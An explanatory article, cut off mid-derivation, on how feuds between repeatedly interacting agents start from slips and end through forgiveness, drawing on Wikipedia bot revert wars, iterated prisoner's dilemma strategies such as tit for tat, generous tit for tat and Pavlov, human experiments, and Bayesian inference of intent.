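# Apology, signalling and de-escalation between autonomous agents after minor conflicts

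## Why can one small mistake start a feud between two agents?

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly will eventually do each other some harm. "Agent" here means a person, program, vehicle or language model system that chooses its own actions. A minor conflict is a small harm between agents that expect to meet again and would both gain from returning to cooperation, such as a missed delivery, a car that cuts in, or a program that overwrites another program's work. The cause may be an accident, a misunderstanding or a bit of opportunism, and the injured agent often cannot tell which. Research on how such conflicts grow and how apology, restraint or payment can end them comes from game theory, biology, psychology, traffic and shipping practice and, most recently, tests of language models.

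### Programs that undid each other's edits

Some of the best-documented conflicts between programs took place on Wikipedia. Volunteers there run bots, which are programs that edit pages without a person approving each change. Any editor, human or bot, can revert an edit by restoring the previous version of the page. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average for humans was 3. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one.

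Much of this is because bots make far more edits than people do, and reverts form a smaller share of bots' edits. The more telling difference is that humans tended to revert each other one-sidedly, whereas two bots tended to trade reverts, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of these conflicts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and the team believed that they ended after 2013, when Wikipedia moved those links into a central database.

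*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) disputed that these were fights. It examined 561,936 cases, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, in which one bot reverted another on an article. In 93.9% of them, the reverted bot did not revert back. The median revert came 62 days after the original edit, a long delay if the bots were fighting. The researchers classified the reverts by the short summaries that bots leave with each edit, and found that 95.8% were maintenance of links and redirects. In one example, human editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, then changed the name back months later. A bot called Xqbot updated a redirect after the first change. DarknessBot, running the same code, updated it after the second, which restored the earlier text. A database query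 counts that as one bot reverting another, though both bots were updating the redirect to match the human editors' changes.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that real conflict accounts for at most 4% of the reverts, and probably about 0.5%. Their estimate is better because they checked what the edits did, not just whether one edit cancelled another, although the large clean-up of links in 2013 inflates the share of harmless reverts in their data. Even 0.5% is about 3,000 reverts, and a few of the cases behind them were clearly feuds.

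The most intense feud began with a bug. In July 2016 CyberBot II, a bot designed to add archive links to dead references, started deleting part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the text back, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The bots made 41 reverts in four days on a single article, about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 reverts across 15 articles. Throughout, CyberBot II's edit summaries read "Rescuing 1 sources". The two developers had no disagreement. Once other Wikipedians raised the problem, CyberBot II's developer switched the bot off, fixed the bug and posted a short note on what had gone wrong.

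Another pair, Mathbot and FrescoBot, had a slower dispute from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot wrote links in a needlessly long form, FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update lengthened them again. Nobody noticed until there had been 41 reverts.

Each of these bots was correcting what its own rules counted as an error, not taking revenge. But each correction prompted the other bot to make one of its own, and nothing within the exchange could end the cycle. Game theorists study the same structure in a much simpler setting, where they can work out exactly how much harm a single mistake does.

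### Why future dealings support cooperation

The setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment either to cooperate, which helps the other at a cost to oneself, or to defect, which means gaining at the other's expense. The usual payoffs, in points, are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

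If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* that the pair will play another. The average length of the game is then 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, or ten rounds when *w* is 0.9. Suppose one player uses tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) calculates what the other player can expect to score against it. When *w* is 0.9, steady cooperation scores 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points on average. Steady defection scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for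 an average total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation scores 26.3. When *w* is 0.3, steady defection scores more than steady cooperation, 5.4 points to 4.3, because the game will probably end before the lost cooperation outweighs the first-round gain.

For these payoffs, the threshold is *w* = 2/3. Above it, neither constant defection nor alternating between defection and cooperation does better than cooperation against a tit-for-tat player, and Axelrod showed that if those two don't, no other strategy does. His *w* can also account for impatience, because a player who cares little about later points is in nearly the same position as one who may never meet the other again.

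Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. People submitted programs for the repeated game, and he matched every program against every other. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 62, and tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. It never outscored its opponent in any match, but it had the highest total because it drew so many opponents into cooperation, answered defection at once and resumed cooperation as soon as the other side did.

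Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code to run on modern machines and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times with different random draws. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats, which suggests its original victory was solid but a little lucky. An entry by Otto Borufsen won most of the rest. It played much like tit for tat but had extra rules for getting out of mutual or alternating defection. Those rules were seldom needed in the original contest, because every move was carried out as chosen and seen correctly by both sides.

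### Slips and misreadings

In real interactions, random error, called noise, can make the action an agent carries out, or the action the other side observes, differ from the action the agent intended. These two kinds of noise affect the agents quite differently.

An implementation error happens when an agent does something other than what it meant to do, and both sides see the act. A teaching exercise from the Cultural Evolution Society gives the example of someone who intends to drive a friend to the airport but marks the wrong date on the calendar and oversleeps. The two agree that the driver didn't come but may disagree about why, since only the driver knows the reason for certain.

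A perception error happens when an agent misreads what the other did. Suppose the driver arrives on time and waits at the front door, while the friend watches the back door, sees no car and takes a taxi. The friend now remembers a broken promise and the driver remembers a wasted trip, so both feel wronged even though neither has any wrongdoing to admit.

In August 2009, an administrator's oversight led two Wikipedia bots to undo each other's edits. Editors had agreed on a new name for a category of Super Nintendo games, and the administrator passed the decision to Cydebot, a bot that moves articles between categories, but forgot to update the page from which another bot, RussBot, took its instructions. Cydebot moved the articles to the new category, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. According to Geiger and Halfaker, both bots were following their instructions correctly,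 but the instructions no longer matched. The exchange ended quickly because RussBot's developer was watching and removed the outdated instruction. The developer also wrote to Cydebot's developer about it.

### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, play the repeated game. They cooperate in round 1 and would keep cooperating indefinitely, but in round 2 A defects by accident.

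| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects (by accident) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, B copies A's accidental defection, while A copies B's cooperation from round 2. In round 4, A copies B's defection and B copies A's cooperation, and they keep swapping moves every round. This is a retaliation spiral, a run of defections in which each side answers the other's last defection. It started with a single mistake, and both players have followed their rule since.

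From round 2 on, each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 it would have earned without the feud. The pair loses 1 point in the round of the slip, when they earn 5 between them instead of 6, and another point in every round that follows. With *w* at 0.9, and counting from round 2, A can expect 26.3 points and B 23.7, when each would have had 30. The pair can therefore expect to lose 10 points to the feud, compared with 1 for the slip itself.

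A perception error also sets off this sequence. If A misreads B's cooperation in round 2 as defection, A defects in round 3, B retaliates in round 4, and the moves then alternate as before. This time, however, the players disagree about who started the feud. A believes B defected first, in round 2, while B believes A defected unprovoked after two rounds of cooperation.

Only another error can end the spiral, but it is equally likely to make things worse. Suppose A is due to defect and B to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both players have cooperated, and cooperation resumes. If B defects by mistake instead, both have defected, and each keeps copying the other's defection, earning 1 point a round until the next error.

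Two tit-for-tat players cannot stay at peace in the long run, however rare errors are. Let *e* be the chance that any given move comes out as its opposite, which Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call the noise level. A's move in round 10 copies B's move in round 9, which copied A's in round 8, and so on back to the start. Likewise, B's move in round 10 copies A's in round 9, which copied B's in round 8. The match therefore consists of two chains of copies that do not affect each other.

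Each chain starts at cooperation and flips with chance *e* at every step. After *n* rounds the probability that a chain stands at cooperation is

½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ.

For any small *e* above zero the second term shrinks towards nothing as *n* grows, so in the long run each chain stands at cooperation half the time. In every round one player's move comes from the first chain and the other player's from the second. Since the chains are independent, the four possible outcomes each come up with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The average payoff is

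(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) derives the same average, 2.25, from the probabilities of moving from each outcome to each of the others. Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would also average 2.25, so over a long enough match, two careful reciprocators who make an occasional mistake do no better than that.

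The size of *e* affects only how fast this happens. Rarer errors start fewer feuds, but they also interrupt fewer, and the two effects cancel out. When one move in a hundred goes wrong, the expected score falls halfway from 3 to 2.25 by about round 43. By round 151, the average length of a match in Axelrod's second tournament, it is about 2.30. When one move in a thousand goes wrong, the score takes until about round 435 to fall halfway. So a pair that meets a few dozen times and almost never errs may avoid a feud. Software agents that exchange thousands of messages can't count on this unless their rules differ from tit for tat.

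Errors also reduce cooperation in a mixed field of strategies, though less severely. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of error on every move. The average rate of cooperation across the field fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat lost first place. Borufsen's entry, which had rules for escaping alternating defection, finished ahead of it. Feuds probably don't fully explain these changes. The new winner cooperated on 61% of its moves, a little below the field's average, while tit for tat cooperated on 70%, so some wariness seems to have helped too. The original entrants had also written their programs for a game without errors, and many would have written them differently had they known there would be errors.

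Axelrod himself wrote that the trouble with tit for tat is that "once a feud gets started ...". He compared this to family feuds in Albania and the Middle East that have run for decades, with each injury repaying the last, until the original offence was lost in the past. The comparison is loose, since feuding families do more than copy the last move. But the model shows that a feud can start without malice or stupidity, between two agents that both want peace and both follow a rule that works well in calm conditions.

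### Two ways out

Either player could have stopped the feud by breaking the copying rule once. If B ignores the accident and cooperates in round 3, B can expect 27 points from round 2 on (again with *w* at 0.9), compared with 23.7 in the feud. If B retaliates but A still cooperates in round 4, A can expect 29.3 points, compared with 26.3. Wu and Axelrod (1995) discuss both kinds of remedy in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generosity means that a reciprocating player sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, and contrition means that a player that defected wrongly accepts the punishment without retaliating.

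The two players face different problems, however, because they know different things. B, the injured agent, has to decide how to respond without knowing whether the defection was an accident or a deliberate attempt to take 5 points. If B lets every defection pass, it will soon meet an opponent that defects every round to take the 5 points. A, the agent at fault, knows that the defection was an accident but has to decide what to show B. In the basic game, A can communicate only through its moves. Where the agents can also talk, A can say that it made a mistake, but an agent that defected on purpose would say the same.

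## How forgiving should an agent be when it cannot tell an accident from an attack?

An agent that cannot tell why the other side defected can still follow a fixed rule that treats all defections alike. Tit for tat is such a rule, but a single mistake can trap two players who use it in a spiral of retaliation. Unconditional cooperation avoids these spirals but lets a constant defector score 5 points every round. The useful rules are more forgiving than tit for tat and less forgiving than unconditional cooperation, and theorists have calculated how forgiving they can be before defectors can exploit them.

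### Forgiving at random

One simple adjustment is tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Two players who use it ignore an isolated slip. But an opponent who works out the rule can defect every other round and never face retaliation. That opponent alternates between 5 and 3 points, an average of 4 per round, when steady cooperation would earn 3.

Generous tit for tat is harder to exploit because the opponent cannot predict which defections will go unpunished. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it forgives a defection with probability *g*. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this randomness as the way around the dilemma between generosity and exploitability. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines a family of rules by their reciprocity, the probability of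 cooperating after the other player cooperated, and their forgiveness, the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Tit for tat has reciprocity 1 and forgiveness 0, and generous tit for tat has reciprocity 1 and forgiveness *g*.

Suppose A and B both use generous tit for tat with *g* = 1/3, and A defects by accident. B retaliates with probability 2/3. If B does retaliate, A answers that defection with probability 2/3, and so on until one of them lets a defection pass. The expected number of further defections is

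2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2.

If both players forgive a defection with probability *g*, one slip leads to (1 − *g*)/*g* further defections on average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the pair loses 1 point for each defection, so when *g* is 1/3 they lose an average of 3 points, including the one for the slip. Two tit-for-tat players would keep losing 1 point a round.

Over a long match in which one move in a hundred goes wrong, two players with *g* = 1/3 average about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that some unconditional generosity can remedy tit for tat's weakness to noise without exposing a player to exploitation. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves more generally that two players always end up cooperating again if both use rules that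 sometimes forgive and neither rule can be exploited for more than the reward of mutual cooperation.

### The largest safe value of *g*

Molander, and later the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, worked out how large *g* can be before exploitation starts to pay. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5 points here), *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), *P* the payoff for mutual defection (1) and *S* the payoff for cooperating against a defector (0). In a very long game, the largest safe *g* is the smaller of

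1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

For the usual payoffs these are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so the limit is one third.

The expression that gives one third is the highest *g* at which an opponent gains nothing by defecting once and then going back to cooperating. The defection gains the opponent *T* − *R*, or 2 points. In the next round the opponent cooperates but meets retaliation with probability 1 − *g*, and each retaliation loses the opponent *R* − *S*, or 3 points. The expected loss is at least as large as the gain when 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be at most 1/3. The same limit applies to an opponent who alternates between defection and cooperation, because that repeats the same two rounds.

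The expression that gives one half is the highest probability of forgiveness, *g*, at which constant defection earns no more than cooperation. A constant defector earns 5 points when the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. Cooperation earns 3 points, so defection does no better as long as *g* is at most 1/2.

Two checks are enough because of a result proved in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024). If one player reacts only to the other's last move, the other always has a best reply that depends only on its own last move and involves no chance. Apart from steady cooperation, the only such replies are constant defection and alternating between cooperation and defection.

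The limit is lower if the game may end soon, because the opponent may escape retaliation. With a chance *w* of another round, the limit falls from one third to 1 − 2/(3*w*), which is about 0.26 when *w* is 0.9 and 0.11 when *w* is 0.75. It reaches zero at *w* = 2/3, where even tit for tat only just supports cooperation.

The limit also depends on how much the agents gain from cooperating. Suppose an agent that cooperates gives up *c* so that the other gains *b*. The two expressions are then equal, and Glynatsi and colleagues give the limit as 1 − *c*/*b*. If *b* is 1.5 times *c*, an agent can safely forgive one defection in three, and if *b* is four times *c*, it can forgive three in four. Agents can be more forgiving when their relationship is more valuable because losing a round of cooperation hurts the defector more.

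Nowak and Sigmund also tested how generosity could spread. Their 1992 simulation started with 100 rules in equal shares, each defined by its two probabilities, and let the rules that scored well multiply. At first the rule closest to constant defection seemed to be driving out all the others. Then a rule close to tit for tat slowly took over, and generous tit for tat later replaced it. Boerlijst and colleagues note that generous tit for tat does very poorly among defectors and needs another strategy to create a cooperative environment first. Sigmund told Discover magazine that he did not want to give the impression that generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

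### Pavlov

Another fixed rule, Pavlov, needs no randomness. It cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. Its other name is win-stay, lose-shift, because a Pavlov player repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If A and B both use Pavlov and A defects by accident in round 2, they recover as follows:

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
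|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects (by accident) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |

The moves differ in round 2, so both players defect in round 3. Those moves match, so both cooperate in round 4, two rounds after the error. Boerlijst and colleagues show that Pavlov also recovers quickly if one player misreads the other's move. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that Pavlov did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

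Pavlov has a serious weakness against opponents that always defect. It defects after a round in which it cooperated and the opponent defected, but once both have defected, it cooperates again. The defector therefore alternates between 5 points and 1, averaging 3, which is as much as it would get from mutual cooperation. Pavlov averages half a point.

Pavlov also deters single defections poorly. In the table, A earns 6 points over rounds 2 and 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, while B earns 1 point instead of 6. Boerlijst and colleagues show that Pavlov is stable only if *T* + *wP* is less than *R* + *wR*. With *T* at 5, *w* would have to be above 1, which is impossible for a probability. With *T* at 3.5, the condition holds whenever *w* is above 1/4.

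The table below compares four rules over long matches with the usual payoffs. An opponent who always cooperated would average 3 points against any of them, so a higher figure in the last two columns means that an opponent gains more by exploiting the rule than by cooperating.

| Rule | Cost to a pair of one slip | Constant defector's average | Alternating opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 point a round, indefinitely | 1 | 2.5 |
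| Tit for two tats | 1 point | 1 | 4 |
| Generous tit for tat, *g* = 1/3 | 3 points on average | 2.33 | 3 |
| Pavlov | 5 points | 3 | 2.25 |

Pavlov has two further problems. If a Pavlov player defects by accident against an agent that always forgives, it keeps defecting, because defection has just earned it 5 points. Pavlov also depends on both players moving at the same time to recover from an error. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) found that when two Pavlov players take turns, as agents that exchange favours or messages often do, one error sends them into a repeating cycle of six turns. Generous tit for tat still works when players take turns, because each defection has a one-in-three chance of going unanswered.

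### Generous and wary strategies in noisy tournaments

In 1991 Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout published the results of a computer tournament in which strategies played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise. Generous strategies, meaning those that cooperated more than their partners did, were quite effective, while tit for tat performed rather poorly.

Knight and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in their noisy rerun of Axelrod's second tournament, where the strategies that did better tended to cooperate less than their partners. Generosity did better in a separate run without noise, which added the strategies from a later tournament to Axelrod's original field. A version of generous tit for tat with *g* at 0.33 came third, one place above tit for tat, so its generosity did it little harm even with no accidents to forgive.

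The two noisy tournaments produced different results at least partly because a strategy's score depends on its opponents. Generosity helps against agents that will return to cooperation if given the chance, but not against agents that defect regardless. When many agents cooperate unconditionally, strategies that exploit them score well. Bendor, Kramer and Stout's result is therefore good evidence against strict tit for tat in noisy conditions, but it doesn't settle how generous an agent should be towards strangers.

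### What people do when errors are possible

Experiments with people help because researchers don't have to guess which strategies to include. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, had participants decide each round how many coins to give a programmed partner. One version of the partner gave back as many coins as it had received in the previous round, and the other gave back one more. Noise, which sometimes made a player's gift smaller than intended, reduced cooperation when the partner reciprocated exactly, but the extra coin overcame this effect. The experiment shows that people respond well to a little generosity, but not whether the generous side comes out ahead when its partners are free to choose their own strategies.

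*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which 384 participants, recruited at Harvard, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other for real money. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average, and no two people played more than one game together. In the main treatments, every move had a 1/8 chance of being switched to its opposite. Players were told when this had happened to their own move but not when it had happened to their partner's, so they often could not tell whether a partner had harmed them by accident or on purpose.

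Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. At a ratio of 1.5, the only equilibrium is for everyone always to defect, because under any other combination of strategies somebody could gain by switching. At the higher ratios, cooperation can also be an equilibrium. Over the last four games of each session, people cooperated 32% of the time at a ratio of 1.5, 49% at 2, 61% at 2.5 and 59% at 4.

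People were more lenient when cooperation was more rewarding. At the three higher ratios, players still cooperated in 63% to 67% of cases when their partner had just defected for the first time, compared with less than 30% at the lowest ratio. They were less likely to return to cooperation after punishing a partner, doing so 18% of the time at a ratio of 2 and about a third of the time at the two highest ratios.

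The possibility of accidents seems to have caused much of this leniency. In control sessions with a ratio of 4 and no errors, 42% of players let the first defection pass, compared with 66% when the error rate was 1/8 and 77% when it was 1/16. Many participants wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Generosity explains less of the leniency, since the amount people gave a stranger in a separate money-dividing task did not predict how lenient they were.

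Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated how many players used each of 20 strategies. Few used tit for tat at the higher ratios, and nobody appeared to use Pavlov, even at a ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium. The common cooperative strategies were lenient, reacting only after two or three defections. Some, like tit for two tats, then punished for a round or two. Others, which the researchers call "Grim", never cooperated again. Grim3, for example, defects permanently after three consecutive rounds in which either player defected. Lenient strategies made up about 60% of play at each of the three higher ratios. Between 14% and 23% of players always defected.

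To see which strategies paid, the team simulated each one against the estimated mix of strategies in its treatment. These are the expected earnings in units:

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Grim3 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |
| Tit for tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Grim | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Pavlov | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |
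| Constant defection | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

At each of the three higher ratios, a lenient strategy earned more than any other that people used. At a ratio of 4, tit for two tats earned about 40% more than constant defection. At a ratio of 1.5, constant defection earned the most, and lenient strategies earned considerably less.

The advantage over tit for tat was small, however, at about 2% for a ratio of 4. Games of eight rounds give a feud little time to do damage, and errors were so frequent that another soon occurs and may end it. Agents that make fewer errors over longer matches would probably gain more from leniency. The comparison between Grim and tit for tat also shows that forgiveness matters most when an agent punishes the first defection, since without it a single accident ends cooperation for good. Grim3 did nearly as well as the forgiving strategies because it waits for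 three bad rounds, so accidents end cooperation less often.

### Defections disguised as accidents

The main objection to leniency is that it invites deliberate defections that look like accidents. If everyone expects one move in eight to go wrong, an agent can defect a few extra times and have those defections mistaken for errors. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* shows that imperfect monitoring does create a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

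Some participants at Harvard reported trying this. They cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that their partner would assume an error. The researchers added such a strategy to their analysis, but estimated its share at no more than 2% in any treatment. A better trick was to defect in the first round and then play a lenient strategy. The best cooperative strategy earned 5.3% less than the best version of this trick at a ratio of 2, 0.9% less at 2.5 and 0.2% less at 4. Hardly anyone used this trick. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that it did not fit people's intuitions about cooperation, and that the gain was too small for them to discover in a 90-minute session. This offers little reassurance about software agents, because a program that searches systematically for the best reply could find even a small gain.

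The formula for *g* offers firmer protection against defections disguised as accidents because it doesn't depend on detecting them. Generous tit for tat punishes two thirds of all defections, whether deliberate or accidental. An agent that defects gains 2 points but loses an expected 2 points in the next round, so it gains nothing by passing off its defections as accidents.

When *g* is exactly one third, though, an exploiter loses nothing. An opponent who alternates between defection and cooperation still averages 3 points a round, while the generous player's average falls to about 2.17. To make exploiters lose points, an agent has to set *g* lower and accept longer feuds after real accidents. With *g* at 0.2, the alternating opponent averages only 2.8 points, but a slip between two players who both use that setting leads to an average of four further defections instead of two.

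The protection also depends on knowing what the other agent stands to gain, because an agent that underestimates the other's temptation will forgive too much. The largest safe *g* falls from 1/3 to 1/6 if *T* is 5.5 instead of 5, and to zero if *T* is 6.

Noise lowers the limit as well, because it loosens the connection between a defection and the response to it. In a game with cost *c*, benefit *b*, error rate *e* and chance *w* of another round, the limit of 1 − *c*/*b* becomes

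1 − *c*/(*bw*(1 − 2*e*)).

For the Harvard experiment, this gives a limit of 0.24 at a ratio of 2, 0.39 at 2.5 and 0.62 at 4. At 1.5 the result is negative, so no amount of forgiveness is safe. The participants let a first defection pass more often than these limits allow, which fits the finding that defecting in the first round would have been slightly advantageous. Frequent accidents give agents more reason to forgive but also reduce how much they can safely forgive.

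A longer memory can spread an agent's response to a defection over more rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues studied rules that count the other player's defections over the last *n* rounds, and found that each defection must lower the chance of cooperation by at least *c*/(*nb*). If the benefit *b* is twice the cost *c* and the agent remembers ten rounds, it can still cooperate 95% of the time after a single defection, and it can be much harsher towards a partner that defects constantly. But the single defection lowers the chance of cooperation by 5 percentage points in each of the next ten rounds. In total, the defector can expect to lose half a round of cooperation, the same as against an agent that remembers only one round and retaliates half the time.

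A rule that ignores motive can deter deliberate defections that look like accidents only if the expected punishment is at least as large as the gain from defecting. It then imposes the same punishment on agents that really did slip. An agent can be gentler with accidents only if it has some evidence of what the other side intended.

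## Can an agent work out whether a defection was intended?

An injured agent usually has some evidence about a defection even when it can't see what the other agent intended. It may know roughly how often errors happen, and it has some expectation of how the other agent behaves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, combines the two. Let *e* again be the error rate, and let *p* be the probability, before the move, that the other agent means to cooperate. If the injured agent then sees a defection, the probability that it was an accident is

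*ep* / (*ep* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the error rate *e* is 5% and the prior probability *p* that the other agent means to cooperate is 90%. In 1,000 such rounds, the other agent means to cooperate 900 times and defects by accident in 45 of them. It means to defect 100 times and does so in 95. Of the 140 defections, 45 (32%) are accidents. The injured agent should therefore conclude that a defection was probably deliberate, even though it was 90% sure beforehand that the other agent meant to cooperate. If it had been 97% sure, the chance of an accident would be 63%.

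An accident is the likelier explanation when *ep* is greater than (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*). Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − *e* − *p* + *ep*, and removing *ep* from both sides leaves

*p* > 1 − *e*.

An agent should attribute a single defection to error only if it expects deliberate defections to be rarer than errors. With an error rate of 5%, it needs to be more than 95% sure beforehand that the other agent intends to cooperate. With an error rate of 1%, it needs to be more than 99% sure, so an agent that seldom makes mistakes gets less benefit of the doubt when it does make one.

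The rule identifies the likelier explanation but doesn't determine the best response. An agent that would lose far more from a feud than from one unpunished defection may do well to forgive even when the chance of an accident is only 32%. The calculation also depends on knowing the error rate. If the injured agent in the example believes that *e* is 15% instead of 5%, it will put the chance of an accident at 61%, so a dishonest agent can gain by appearing prone to errors.

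### Comparing a defection with past behaviour

The most obvious basis for *p* is the other agent's past behaviour. Au and Nau illustrate this with a British officer's story from the trenches of the First World War. A salvo of shells landed during a quiet spell, and British soldiers swore at the Germans opposite. A German climbed onto his parapet, shouted that his side was very sorry, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour.

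Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy, applies the same reasoning to the noisy prisoner's dilemma:

1. It tracks how often the other player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, giving more weight to recent rounds. Until it has data, it assumes that the other player uses tit for tat.
2. When the other player has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, the program treats that response as a fixed rule, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation".
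3. When the other player breaks a fixed rule, the program counts a violation but goes on planning as if the rule still held.
4. If the other player follows the rule the next time it applies, the program treats the violation as noise and resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the best version, the program concludes that the other player's behaviour has changed and learns new rules.
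5. In each round, it works out which moves would score best over about the next 60 rounds against the behaviour it has learned, and plays the first of them.

Against a player that behaves like tit for tat, the best plan is always to cooperate, so the program does not retaliate after an accident. Waiting also makes it respond late when the other player really has turned hostile. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, argue that this delay is worth accepting because it loses a few points, whereas in their experience it is hard to restore cooperation once both sides are defecting.

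Au and Nau entered the program in a 2005 competition with 165 entries, matches of 200 rounds and a 10% error rate. Seven of its nine versions finished in the top ten. The best came third, with an average of 408 points a match. Tit for two tats and tit for tat both averaged about 388 and came 30th and 33rd. The two programs that finished higher than Au and Nau's each had 19 helper programs, which their designers had entered to give them points. When Au and Nau averaged each winner's score with those of its helpers, both averages were below 380.

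The program did well because it was forgiving without being easy to exploit. Against entries outside the helper teams, 54% of its rounds ended in mutual cooperation, compared with 55% for tit for two tats and 33% for tit for tat. But it cooperated with a defecting opponent in only 15% of rounds, while the other two did so in 20%. Au and Nau also entered a program that learned opponents' habits in a similar way but did not check for noise. It came around 30th in three of the competition's five runs and around 70th in the other two. They attribute these results to clusters of errors, which can distort an average of recent moves. At a 10% error rate, a player has an 84% chance of making errors in two consecutive rounds at some point in a match.

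Later tests of the Derived Belief Strategy gave mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times with a 5% error rate, and the strategy won about three quarters of the runs. But with its default settings, it did not win at a 1% error rate. In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), which covers 45,686 simulated tournaments, it ranked highly only in those without noise. The strategy has a setting for the expected noise level, so a mismatch between that setting and the real error rate may explain some of the weaker results.

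A patient opponent could also exploit the violation count. Suppose it builds up a record of cooperation and then defects in every third round. It always returns to following the rule before the count reaches the threshold, so the program keeps treating the defections as noise. If the program keeps cooperating, the opponent averages 3.67 points a round and the program averages 2.

### Inferring intentions over several rounds

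Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that applies Bayes' rule directly. It treats the other player's intentions as hidden and the moves it sees as noisy evidence of them. It is given the true error rate and learns from experience how the other player tends to respond. When it chooses a move, it weighs the points it expects to earn against what it would learn about the other player. Mahadew and Shock compared it with a similar agent that assumes every move was intended.

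To judge several rounds together, Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations for *k* defections in *h* rounds that follow mutual cooperation. In one, the other player meant to cooperate throughout, which has a prior probability of *p*ʰ, and each defection was an error. In the other, which gets the remaining probability of 1 − *p*ʰ, the other player meant to defect throughout, and each cooperation was an error. The friendly explanation is more likely when

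*p*ʰ*e*ᵏ(1 − *e*)ʰ⁻ᵏ > (1 − *p*ʰ)(1 − *e*)ᵏ*e*ʰ⁻ᵏ.

Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives

*k* < ½[*h* + ln(*p*ʰ/(1 − *p*ʰ)) / ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)].

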